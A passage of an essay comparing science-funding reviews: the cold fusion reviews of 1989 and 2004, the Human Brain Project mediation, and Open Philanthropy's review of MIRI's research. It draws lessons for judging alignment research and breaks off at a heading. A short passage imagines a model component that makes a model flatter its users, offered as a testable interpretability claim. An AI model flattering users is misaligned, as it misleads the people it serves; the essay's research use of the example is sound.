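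Some panel members had already taken a position on cold fusion or had worked in a competing field. Mark Wrighton's group at MIT had looked for excess heat and found none, and the panel listed that result among the negative ones. Steven Koonin, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had told a meeting of physicists on May 1 that the Utah claims were a product of incompetence and perhaps delusion. Kenneth Fowler had spent much of his career on conventional fusion, which competed for the same money. None of the groups that reported excess heat had a member on the panel.

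The panel partly made up for this by visiting the claimants, whereas ALPAC had never heard from Georgetown. In June and July, its members went to six laboratories, five of which had reported heat or neutrons. Members never saw a cell on these visits that its owners said was producing excess heat at the time. One group at Texas A&M University withdrew its claim during the panel's visit.

### Weighing the failed replications

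The panel's tables list 16 groups that reported excess heat, or bursts of it, in at least some cells and 26 that found none. These totals did little to settle the dispute, because supporters blamed every failure on the wrong palladium, too weak a current or too short a run.

The panel checked these explanations against the experiments that had reported heat. Those groups had used many different batches of palladium. Some had used weaker currents than the groups that found nothing, and some had seen heat within hours. Deuterium takes only about two hours to fill a palladium electrode one millimetre thick, so there was no obvious reason to wait for weeks, as supporters often recommended. The British laboratory at Harwell had run cells for up to 33 days without result. Even when claimants supplied the cells or materials, other laboratories mostly found no heat.

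The panel also found faults in every positive report that it could study in detail. Many groups' calibration methods tended to overestimate the heat, and an error of a few per cent would have invalidated nearly all the claims. No group had run as many control cells as test cells. Neutron counts were also unreliable. The Department of Energy (1989), in a summary of its laboratories' work for the panel, reported that Sandia National Laboratories had run Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons. However, Sandia's detectors had produced unexpected false signals that resembled both single neutrons and bursts of neutrons.

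Theory made the claim even less plausible. Deuterium nuclei in palladium are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as the two nuclei in a molecule of deuterium gas. The panel calculated that even a mass of that gas equal to the Sun's would produce only one fusion a year.

Critics have accused the panel of letting theory overrule experiment. John Bockris's group at Texas A&M had found tritium without the neutrons that should accompany it, and Richard Garwin, a panel member from IBM, rejected the tritium for that reason. In its notes, New Energy Times' *1989 DOE Cold Fusion Review Archive* objects that he was relying on theory. The objection is reasonable, since an unknown process need not produce tritium and neutrons in the known proportions. But Garwin's theory came from decades of measurements. Tritium nuclei from fusion move fast, and some of them must hit deuterium nuclei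 and release neutrons. The panel's report concluded only that the tritium did not come from the known reaction, and it recommended further experiments to check the tritium results.

### The preamble and the recommendations

The panel opened its conclusions with an unusually cautious preamble. Later histories report that Ramsey threatened to resign unless his colleagues included it. In it, the panel wrote that "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary" and conceded that nobody could disprove every claim, because supporters could always attribute a failed experiment to unknown causes.

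The preamble softened the tone without changing the advice. The panel recommended against special funding and any dedicated programme or research centre. It was sympathetic to "modest support for carefully focused and cooperative experiments within the present funding system". It said researchers should use closed cells in which the gases recombine, exchange materials, and measure heat and fusion products in the same cell at the same time. The full advisory board approved the report unanimously.

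The panel had already expressed sympathy for careful experiments in an interim report in July. The Los Angeles Times quoted that passage in its article about the report, but the headline, *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, contradicted it, so newspaper readers would have got a simpler message.

The department's laboratories had by then spent about $1 million a month for three or four months on attempts to repeat the Utah experiment. The panel estimated total American spending on testing the claim at several tens of millions of dollars, about as much as Peterson had asked Congress to contribute to his institute. Utah's state government did pay for a smaller institute, which closed in 1991.

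### The second review

About 150 people attended a cold fusion conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2003. Its organiser, Peter Hagelstein of MIT, said in Physics Today's *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion* that it had become clear since 1989 that the excess heat was real. That September he asked the Department of Energy to review cold fusion again.

Hagelstein and four colleagues wrote the paper under review and chose the six research groups that would present their work. The Department of Energy chose the reviewers. Nine experts in nuclear physics, materials science and electrochemistry had about a month to read the paper, and nine others heard the presentations in a single day. Department officials then summarized the 18 reviewers' separate comments in the *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004). Letting the applicants choose the evidence gave them a fair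 chance to make their best case. But the reviewers visited no laboratories, so they had less opportunity than the 1989 panel to find faults in the equipment.

The 2004 reviewers split about evenly on whether the excess heat was real. Doubters said the extra power was often only a few per cent of the power supplied, so a calibration error could explain it. They added that a cell can give out extra power for a while without producing more energy than it takes in over the whole experiment. The applicants had written that researchers could reproduce the effect at will under the right conditions. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, disagreed and said that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than ten years.

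The reviewers were less divided about fusion. Two-thirds of those who commented did not find the evidence conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced. Researchers had detected helium-4 in five of 16 cells that seemed to produce excess heat, typically at levels very close to background. Air contains helium, so a small leak could have produced the same reading.

Beaudette (2005), an advocate of the research, emphasised that half of the reviewers had found the evidence for heat compelling, and argued that the discovery, if confirmed, would amount to a new scientific field. The split shows that competent people could take the evidence for heat seriously, but it does not confirm the effect, because the reviewers judged a paper by the field's supporters and did not repeat the experiments.

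Nearly all the reviewers thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals, and none recommended a dedicated federal programme. Several thought more experiments of the same kind would teach little. The reviewers suggested studying deuterium-loaded metals with modern tools and using better detectors to look for particles from thin foils. They generally liked some experiments in which researchers fired beams of deuterium at loaded metal, though many considered these peripheral.

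### Whether the verdict closed the field

Both reviews had left open the possibility of ordinary grants, but researchers complain that these were not available in practice. Messinger, Metzler and Price, in *Gatekeeping* (2026), describe cold fusion as one of the most public episodes of gatekeeping in modern science. They write that within months of the announcement, scientists came to regard the claims as disreputable as well as false, and they quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who called cold fusion "a pariah field". In 2010 an anonymous referee rejected a paper whose procedure seemed rigorous, mainly because it tried to rehabilitate cold fusion. If a referee rejects papers for that reason, no evidence for cold fusion can change his mind.

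The field did have some money. *Cold Fusion & LENR* (Ventura, 2026), an interview with Hagelstein's co-applicant David Nagel, describes research at three US Navy laboratories and at NASA. Industry and foreign governments also provided support. The sceptics' main reply is that supporters had 15 years before the second review and never produced an experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. Supporters can answer that small, isolated groups were never likely to manage this, an explanation that Google later tested.

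In 2015 Matthew Trevithick of Google began assembling a team of about 30 researchers from universities and national laboratories, with $10 million from the company. They published their results in *Nature* in 2019. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), they tested 420 samples of nickel powder, which an Italian group had said produced heat, and found no excess heat. They also repeated a Los Alamos experiment for weeks at a time without finding extra tritium.

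The team had more trouble testing palladium. Supporters had long said that fusion might begin only when the metal held at least 0.875 deuterium atoms for each palladium atom, and the team passed that level only twice in several dozen attempts. Its results are strong evidence against the nickel and tritium claims but, for this reason, much weaker evidence against the original palladium claim. The researchers considered continued scepticism justified but did not rule cold fusion out. They still wanted what they called a reference experiment, which would give unambiguous evidence and which others could verify.

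In 2023 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, divided $10 million among eight projects on low-energy nuclear reactions, the name many in the field prefer for cold fusion. The programme was small, but both reviews had advised against dedicated programmes of this kind.

### Beam-driven fusion in metals

Recent headlines about fusion in palladium mostly concern experiments in which a beam supplies the energy to bring nuclei together. Ernest Rutherford and Mark Oliphant produced fusion this way in 1934 by firing deuterium nuclei at a solid target that contained deuterium. Nobody disputes that this works, but the beam uses far more energy than the fusion returns. Fleischmann and Pons claimed in 1989 that fusion occurred without a beam.

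Curtis Berlinguette, a leader of the Google programme, combined the two methods at the University of British Columbia. His group fired a beam at one side of a palladium foil and used electrolysis to push more deuterium in from the other side. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports 15% more fusion than with the beam alone. The apparatus consumed 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt, according to Nature Asia (2025).

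The most surprising result came from another pair of Google-funded researchers, Jeremy Munday of the University of California, Davis and Thomas Schenkel of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, this time with ARPA-E's money. In theory, the chance that two deuterium nuclei fuse falls with their collision energy E roughly as exp(−√(986/E)), where E is in kiloelectronvolts (keV). Fusion should therefore be about 10²² times less likely at 0.25 keV than at 6.5 keV. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* that the rate in palladium and titanium fell as expected at first but levelled off below 2.5 keV. At the lowest energy it was more than 10¹⁸ times the predicted rate for bare nuclei, but the predicted rate is so small that the measured one was still far too low to be useful for energy.

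The team also ran the electrolysis with the beam off, and the proton signal fell to background. This was close to the 1989 setup, with deuterium packed into palladium from heavy water, and the researchers saw no sign of fusion.

Czerski, Dubey and colleagues (2026), a group in Szczecin, Poland, make a bolder claim about the levelling-off. In *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*, they argue that each incoming nucleus heats a tiny track in the metal to about 1,000 kelvin, and that deuterium already in the track then fuses at ordinary thermal energies. They cite the energy of the emitted protons, which suggests that the nuclei were almost at rest when they fused. Munday's group instead suspects that the metal's electrons and defects partly shield the nuclei from each other's repulsion. In Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, Konrad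 Czerski says that the two groups' palladium results agree well but their titanium results differ.

If Czerski is right, fusion in metal can happen at much lower energies than most physicists believed in 1989. He would still need a beam to start it, and neither group has measured excess heat. The results undermine one of the 1989 panel's supporting conclusions, that nothing known about deuterium in solids suggested palladium or titanium made fusion more likely. They don't affect the panel's main conclusion, that nobody had convincingly linked the reported heat to fusion.

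### What would have settled the matter

The two sides broadly agreed on what would be convincing. The panel wanted to see heat and a matching quantity of fusion products from the same cell. Hagelstein and his colleagues accepted this standard in 2004 when they argued that their cells made helium-4 in proportion to the heat. By their account, each watt of heat should come with about 260 billion helium atoms a second, which the panel had considered easy to detect. If one laboratory after another had measured heat and helium in this proportion, the results would have overturned both reviews, even if theory predicted otherwise.

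Reviewers of alignment research often have no such observation to look for, since the systems of most concern may not exist yet. A method's failure on today's models would be strong evidence against it, but success would not show that it works on those future systems. Cold fusion was nearly the opposite case, because one repeatable success would have established it, while no number of failures could rule it out.

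Researchers can agree on how to test narrower claims about alignment. If an interpretability group reports that a particular component causes a model to flatter its users, another laboratory can switch off that component and count how often the model still flatters them.

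## The mediation of the Human Brain Project, 2014–2015

In July 2014, 154 neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme whose founder had promised to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer. Disputes among researchers had also helped prompt the Lighthill report, but this time the critics asked for a review themselves. The project's board set up a mediation committee, which agreed with the critics on nearly every point and recommended new management and a different mix of research. The project continued until 2023.

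### What Markram promised

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), told a TED audience in 2009 that he could simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion connections between them within ten years. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that he also suggested the simulation would bring benefits including new drugs, fewer animal experiments and a better understanding of Alzheimer's disease. He had been modelling a small piece of rat brain since 2005 but had not yet published a comprehensive account of the results in a peer-reviewed journal.

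Many neuroscientists doubted that the idea made sense. They argued that a copy of the brain's wiring would explain little about memory or emotion, just as an atom-by-atom copy of a computer's hardware would explain little about its software. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the project's first phase, recalls that even most participants thought a full simulation unlikely within ten years. In *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023), he adds that most people in such "blue sky" projects probably did not feel obliged to deliver what they had promised.

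The formal proposal was more careful. Its aims were to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (quoted in Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). The planned budget was about €1 billion over ten years. The European Commission would pay half, and most of the rest would come from EU member states.

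### A secret jury

The project's money came from the Commission's directorate for digital technology, which in 2009 began planning "flagship" projects to help European industry catch up with the United States. A jury of 25 experts chose two of six finalists, the Human Brain Project and a project to develop graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, and the rest came from other fields. The Commission never named the jurors, saying it wanted to protect them from personal and professional repercussions.

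Christoph Ebell, who later became the Human Brain Project's executive director, said Markram had told officials "exactly what they wanted to hear". Both applicants and officials had reason to exaggerate, because they had to justify such a large sum. According to Frégnac, the contract that Markram and EPFL negotiated with the Commission put more weight on databases and supercomputers, and less on basic brain science, than the proposal the jury had chosen.

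### The open letter

The project started in October 2013. At the end of May 2014 its executive board, made up of Markram and two colleagues, cut cognitive neuroscience from the core plan for the second phase. Cognitive neuroscientists study how the brain produces perception, emotion and decisions. The project's leaders said this work would become important once the computing platforms were in place. Stanislas Dehaene, who had led the cognitive research, withdrew on May 30, and 18 laboratories lost their place in the plan.

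The critics thought the cut had turned a brain project into a computing project. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, helped to organise the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), dated July 7. Its first 154 signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October. More than 800 people eventually signed it.

The Commission was about to review the project before renewing its funding. The signatories wanted that review to be open, with named and independent reviewers. Some of these reviewers would sit on an outside steering committee to make sure the project followed their advice. Otherwise, the signatories wanted the Commission to give the money to individual neuroscientists through competitive grants. They also pledged not to apply for "partnering projects", the associated research that member states were supposed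 to fund. This was a serious threat because partnering projects made up about €50 million of the planned €100 million a year.

In Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, Markram called the accusations about transparency "entirely groundless" and said the critics were a minority of the project's participants. Karlheinz Meier, the physicist in charge of computing and robotics, said his section was content and wondered whether biologists were simply less used to projects of this size. The dispute did seem confined to the neuroscientists, but the project was building its tools for them.

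### The mediation committee

Some press accounts say Markram started the mediation, and others say the Commission did. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the Commission, say the project's board of directors formally made the decision. In October 2014 the board appointed Wolfgang Marquardt, an engineer who headed the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, to chair it. The project had therefore commissioned its own reviewers, which would normally be a bad sign.

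However, the board also chose some people who were not allies of the project. The committee's 27 members came from inside and outside the project and had experience in neuroscience and in running large institutions. Peter Dayan of University College London had signed the open letter. Andreas Herz of Munich had helped to build a network of German centres for computational neuroscience. The network withdrew in 2011 after theorists fell out with Markram over the project's plans.

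Marquardt's position was more awkward, because Jülich's supercomputing centre already worked with the project and the scientific leadership later moved from EPFL to Jülich. There is no evidence that he steered the committee towards that outcome, and all but two of its members supported the conclusions. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would still have disqualified him.

The committee considered both sides' arguments. Under its terms of reference, it was to propose "a restructured concerted governance structure and a balanced scientific structure". It therefore had to work out how to repair the project and had not been asked whether the project should continue.

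### Conflicts of interest and unrealistic promises

The mediators published a 53-page report in March 2015. They found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, which divided the money among 112 institutions. Several board members, including Markram, had benefited from their own funding decisions. Markram also reported to the advisory boards and was a member of all of them. Dayan told Scientific American that he could not remember a project of this size being run so badly.

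The mediators also wrote that the project's publicity had raised "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and that the project had lost scientific credibility as a result. They wanted the project to choose a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available, and to describe them accurately. Their other scientific recommendations included bringing back cognitive neuroscience, using models of the brain at several scales, and opening part of the budget to competition among outside groups.

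Some of this advice was hard to reconcile. Research Professional News reported that the mediators also warned of a shortage of money, caused by lower EU funding, widening scientific goals and national agencies' reluctance to become partners. Restoring a whole area of research would widen the goals again. The mediators recommended doing fewer things overall, which left the project to decide what else to drop.

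### The Commission's own reviewers

The Commission's experts had already reached similar conclusions. Swissinfo reported in autumn 2014 that the evaluators of the plan for the next phase wanted cognitive neuroscience restored and the governance revised. Early in 2015, another 19 experts reviewed the first year's work over three days in Brussels. According to Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP*, they praised the tools but asked for a more efficient organisation and "clear messages based on concrete project expectations".

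These reviewers stayed anonymous, contrary to the demand in the letter, and left the details of reform to the mediators. The Human Brain Project (2015) told its funders that the review was positive, while Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, took it to mean that the project must reform or die.

The mediators were much more explicit about conflicts of interest. The open letter had described most of the project's main problems eight months earlier, and the Commission's experts had confirmed several. But a public report by a group with members from both sides was harder for the project's leaders to dismiss as the view of a minority.

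### New management

On February 26, 2015, before the mediators had published their report, the board of directors voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The 22-member board took over the committee's powers and in March voted to restore cognitive neuroscience. The project opened €8.9 million, previously reserved for insiders, to general competition, and in September it selected four outside proposals in systems and cognitive neuroscience. Ebell said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years.

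Mainen thought the mediation had been "executed quite well" and had supported the letter's criticisms. But he told Science|Business (*Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*) that he could not yet see what practical effect the new management would have. Some neuroscientists still stayed away from the project. The project's leadership changed several more times between 2016 and 2020.

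### From a simulated brain to shared tools

In 2016 the project launched six computing platforms, including ones for brain simulation, data analysis and robotics. They were largely separate at first, but in its last three years the project joined them into EBRAINS, an online collection of data, brain maps and software that researchers anywhere can use.

Markram had wanted to reconstruct the brain from detailed data on its cells and molecules. Under Jülich's leadership, the project concentrated more on brain imaging and on models that average the activity of many neurons. Frégnac attributes this shift more to the governance change the mediators had proposed, which altered who made the decisions, than to any new scientific view of the brain.

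Frégnac also doubts that power spread as widely as the reformers intended. He suspects that the groups with steady funding throughout had close ties to whichever institution was in charge, first EPFL and then Jülich. He notes that nobody has tested this by tracing the grants and collaborations over the ten years.

By the end, the project's own scientists had given up the founder's goal. They wrote that a full replica of the brain was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use".

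### The final verdicts

The project ended in September 2023 after receiving €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that about 500 scientists took part. They published more than 3,000 papers and other works, mapped some 200 brain regions in three dimensions and identified six regions that nobody had described before. They also modelled part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory, with about 5 million neurons, roughly one 17,000th of the number in a whole human brain.

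The best-known medical application is a computer model of an individual epilepsy patient's brain, built to help surgeons find where seizures start. Viktor Jirsa of Aix-Marseille University began a trial in 2019 that recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. The results were not yet available when Pipa and colleagues finished their assessment in July 2024.

Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five, were very favourable. They wrote that the project had responded in full to the mediators and established a new paradigm of digital neuroscience. They noted that it had exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS and contributing to it. But the project had set those targets itself, and the targets measured use of its tools better than what anyone had learned about the brain. The panel made more modest claims about that learning, and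 described the effort to connect cells with behaviour as still in its early phase.

Frégnac called the results disappointing for so much money. He objected that the project had filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start, and had initially estimated that administration would cost as much as the whole budget for theoretical neuroscience. Nobody held the project to the same standard from beginning to end, because it kept revising its objectives and the Commission kept changing its reviewers. Fred Wolf, a theorist at Göttingen who left after signing the letter, had expected at least one conceptual breakthrough in ten years and saw none.

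Frégnac contrasts this with the graphene project, which had delivered 60–70% of its promised applications by its final report. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the graphene researchers were developing uses for a known material. But it suggests that the jury made its most expensive mistake in 2013, when it endorsed a goal that nobody knew how to reach.

### Reviewing governance and reviewing science

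ALPAC and Lighthill mainly judged whether a line of research would produce useful results, while the mediators spent much of their effort on who made the decisions and who received the money. Those questions are easier to answer, because anyone with the membership lists and the budget can see that board members are funding themselves, without first deciding whether a computer can simulate a brain. This probably helps explain how a committee drawn from both camps could reach near agreement.

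Fixing the governance can also improve the science, since outside groups with better ideas get a chance to compete. But a project can distribute money fairly and still have a poor purpose. The mediators gave sensible scientific advice, but they assumed that one large consortium would go on spending the money.

There is a good case that the Commission should have broken up the project instead. The goal of simulating a whole brain had been the main justification for such a large consortium, and without it most of the research could have competed for ordinary grants. The signatories had proposed this as their fallback. The modelling approach behind the epilepsy trial dates from 2008, five years before the project began, so the developers might well have found support elsewhere.

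The US BRAIN Initiative, announced in 2013, offered an alternative model. It met similar complaints about vague goals, and its organisers put it on hold while 15 leading scientists spent a year redefining it, partly in public workshops. They settled on developing tools to measure and stimulate the brain, with many teams competing for grants.

Defenders of the European project can reply that atlases and shared databases need coordination over many years, which individual grants rarely provide. Jirsa said he could not have run his trial without EBRAINS. Even Dayan and Mainen supported the work on computational tools, and John Ngai, the director of the BRAIN Initiative, considers EBRAINS valuable. If the project had closed, its money might not have gone to neuroscientists, because the money came from a budget for digital technology.

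These replies are good reasons to keep the tools, but much weaker reasons to keep everything else. In January 2024 the Commission granted EBRAINS €38 million to last until 2026, roughly €13 million a year. The Human Brain Project had received an average of about €61 million a year. Building such a platform costs more than maintaining it, so the saving would have been smaller than the difference between those figures. Still, the Commission could have paid for the tools as a smaller project in 2015 and opened the rest of the money to all neuroscientists.

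## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research, 2016–2017

In 2016 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had twelve researchers read recent work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied the mathematics of ideal reasoning. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed, and the funder gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it had considered. A year later the funder more than doubled its annual support, largely because one expert had praised a newer result. Unlike Lighthill, Open Philanthropy agreed with MIRI that its problem was important, but doubted that this kind of mathematics would help solve it.

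### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

The funder's doubts predated the review. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed MIRI, which was then called the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, he wrote that the institute's case for its own importance was wrong and badly argued, and that its work might make an AI catastrophe more likely (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought it had neglected the difference between a "tool" AI, which works out an answer and displays it as Google Maps does, and an "agent" AI, which acts on the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that getting the mathematics right would not be much easier for a tool than for an agent.

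Karnofsky also rejected an argument common among the institute's donors, that even a small chance that the institute was right justified supporting it. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour.

MIRI took its present name in 2013 and turned to full-time technical research. By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. He was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, and was one of the three people whose opinions decided the MIRI grant.

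### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

MIRI called its research agenda "Agent Foundations". Its researchers argued that people who design very capable AI without a sound theory of reasoning and decision-making will make mistakes, some of them disastrous. They therefore worked on idealised reasoners first, ignoring whether these could run on a real computer.

One problem MIRI studied was how to reason about uncertainty in mathematics. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, and a sensible person would give it a one-in-ten chance of being 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so the probability that it is 7 must be 0 or 1, even for a reasoner with no time to calculate it.

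In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI released a solution called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices. A contract on a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell the contract. The reasoner faces every trader whose strategy a reasonably fast program could carry out. It is a logical inductor if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

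Suppose a reasoner offers 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a distant digit of pi is 7, and keeps offering that price for one digit after another. A trader who sells it every contract makes an average profit of 20 cents, because only about one contract in ten pays out. The profit grows without limit as the digits continue, so a logical inductor must lower its price to about 10 cents. It learns to do this long before it can compute the digits. The team proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one, though it is far too slow for practical use.

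### Five results and twelve reviewers

Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and put five under review. One was logical induction, which nobody had written up yet. "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" were earlier attempts at parts of the same problem, and Vanessa Kosoy's unfinished draft on "optimal predictors" took another approach to it. The fifth result, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was a program that lets a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs.

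MIRI had a slightly different list in mind. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, published his correspondence with Beckstead from before the review. Soares counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result because neither was very interesting alone. His other choice was a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns how agents can form accurate beliefs about one another. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than he gave any of the papers under review. The funder left it out to avoid a conflict of interest, because it built on work with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers. The funder also favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what further hires would contribute.

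The eight outside reviewers, all anonymous, were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The funder chose them for their expertise in the papers' subjects. The other four reviewers were the funder's technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisers read each written paper. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard about logical induction in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying the agenda, and afterwards the advisers and staff met for a day to compare impressions.

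Beckstead asked the academics whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited time for deduction. He said he did not want their opinion on whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. He put that question to the advisers, and also asked them how far the papers advanced MIRI's agenda on its own terms.

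### The reviews

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much opinions varied. The outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's program called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. An adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", because real AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems. Another adviser rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

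"Inductive Coherence" fared worse. One professor found it clear and apparently correct but could not see why anyone would want the property it defined. The algorithm's running time grew double-exponentially, and a reasoner who stopped it early probably could not tell how far its answer was from the final one. The same professor had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors had "no real computer science sensibilities". A second reviewer wanted natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares agreed that the paper needed them.

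Both outside reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought its main results were not hard to derive. One thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The other thought a specialist would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write a correct proof, which the reviewer thought MIRI had not done. Soares, who had expected nobody to find serious errors, admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. The second reviewer also asked why the paper had not used a simpler standard method, and Soares pointed to an example in the paper built to show that the method fails.

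Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative" because some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable.

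### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It thought it could justify any yearly sum from zero to that amount, and settled on $500,000 for one year. This was still the largest grant MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016), and about a quarter of its annual budget.

Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for reasons other than the quality of the papers. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had inspired other researchers. It had recently begun a second agenda closer to machine learning. Its senior staff had also spent a great deal of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved some compensation for it.

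Open Philanthropy also allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. Christiano had thought about these questions longest and was the most optimistic of the advisers, possibly because he understood them best. Even if he was right, few other funders would support the research. Open Philanthropy could say publicly that it was unconvinced and still pay to find out more, though it warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. ALPAC and Lighthill could not hedge in this way, because they gave advice and left others to decide the funding amounts.

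Open Philanthropy's mixed review may have cost MIRI other donations. MIRI's autumn fundraiser missed its target, and its staff wondered whether donors had given less because of the review or because they now expected Open Philanthropy to pay for everything.

### The 2017 grant and one favourable review

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy renewed its support early, granting MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

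Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for a large grant to MIRI. One was that the funder had made several other grants in AI safety, so this one would look less like a special endorsement. The other was that a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety, and whom the wider field considered outstanding, had given logical induction a "very positive review". The funder had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

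One favourable review could outweigh several unfavourable ones because even worthwhile research was likely to be rated poorly. Soares believed in the research, but he had predicted an 80% chance that an outside reviewer would rate "Inductive Coherence" bad or middling. Suppose worthwhile research would get such a rating 80% of the time and worthless research 95% of the time. An unfavourable review then multiplies the odds that the research is worthless by 95/80, or about 1.2. A favourable review multiplies the odds that it is worthwhile by 20/5, or 4, which cancels about eight unfavourable ones.

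The 95% is an assumption, and the calculation works only if Open Philanthropy did not go looking for a favourable opinion. If a dozen people had read the research, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them would judge it favourably even if it were worthless. It therefore matters how Open Philanthropy found this reviewer and how many others it asked, but it published neither those details nor the review. It told someone who asked that it lacked permission to share the reviewer's name or reasoning. Open Philanthropy explained the much larger 2017 grant in a few paragraphs, although it had published pages of explanation and most of the reviews with its 2016 decision.

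Dewey had meanwhile estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of the agenda would significantly help people build aligned AI. He wanted the work to continue but was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand. A 10% chance of greatly reducing a catastrophic risk can justify a large grant, and it is larger than the tiny chances Karnofsky had refused to be swayed by in 2012. But it is hard to see how a funder could tell 10% from 1% when most of its evidence was the differing intuitions of a few researchers.

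### Who could judge relevance

Beckstead's instructions let the academics judge whether a proof was new or difficult without accepting that AI was dangerous. This largely avoided the problem critics see in such reviews, that academics cannot judge whether research will reduce a risk they don't believe in. The academics also had to say whether the results improved the understanding of reasoning, and here the professors and MIRI wanted different things. The professors wanted methods that a real decision-maker with limited time could use. Soares replied that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". Existing theories of ideal reasoning were impossible to compute, so even an algorithm too slow to use was progress.

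The advisers accepted the risk, and Soares traced most of their disagreement with MIRI to two of his own beliefs. He thought it would be much harder to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of how they reason. He also thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI was developed first. Reading the papers could not have settled either point, because both were about the future of AI.

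MIRI also argued that outsiders needed long conversations to see why it had chosen these problems, and mathematicians often have trouble explaining their intuitions. But Dewey had worked with MIRI before, had 100 hours to understand the agenda, and remained unconvinced. If he was not qualified to judge it, almost nobody outside MIRI was, and a funder would have had to take MIRI's word for the agenda's value.

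### The advisers' own agendas

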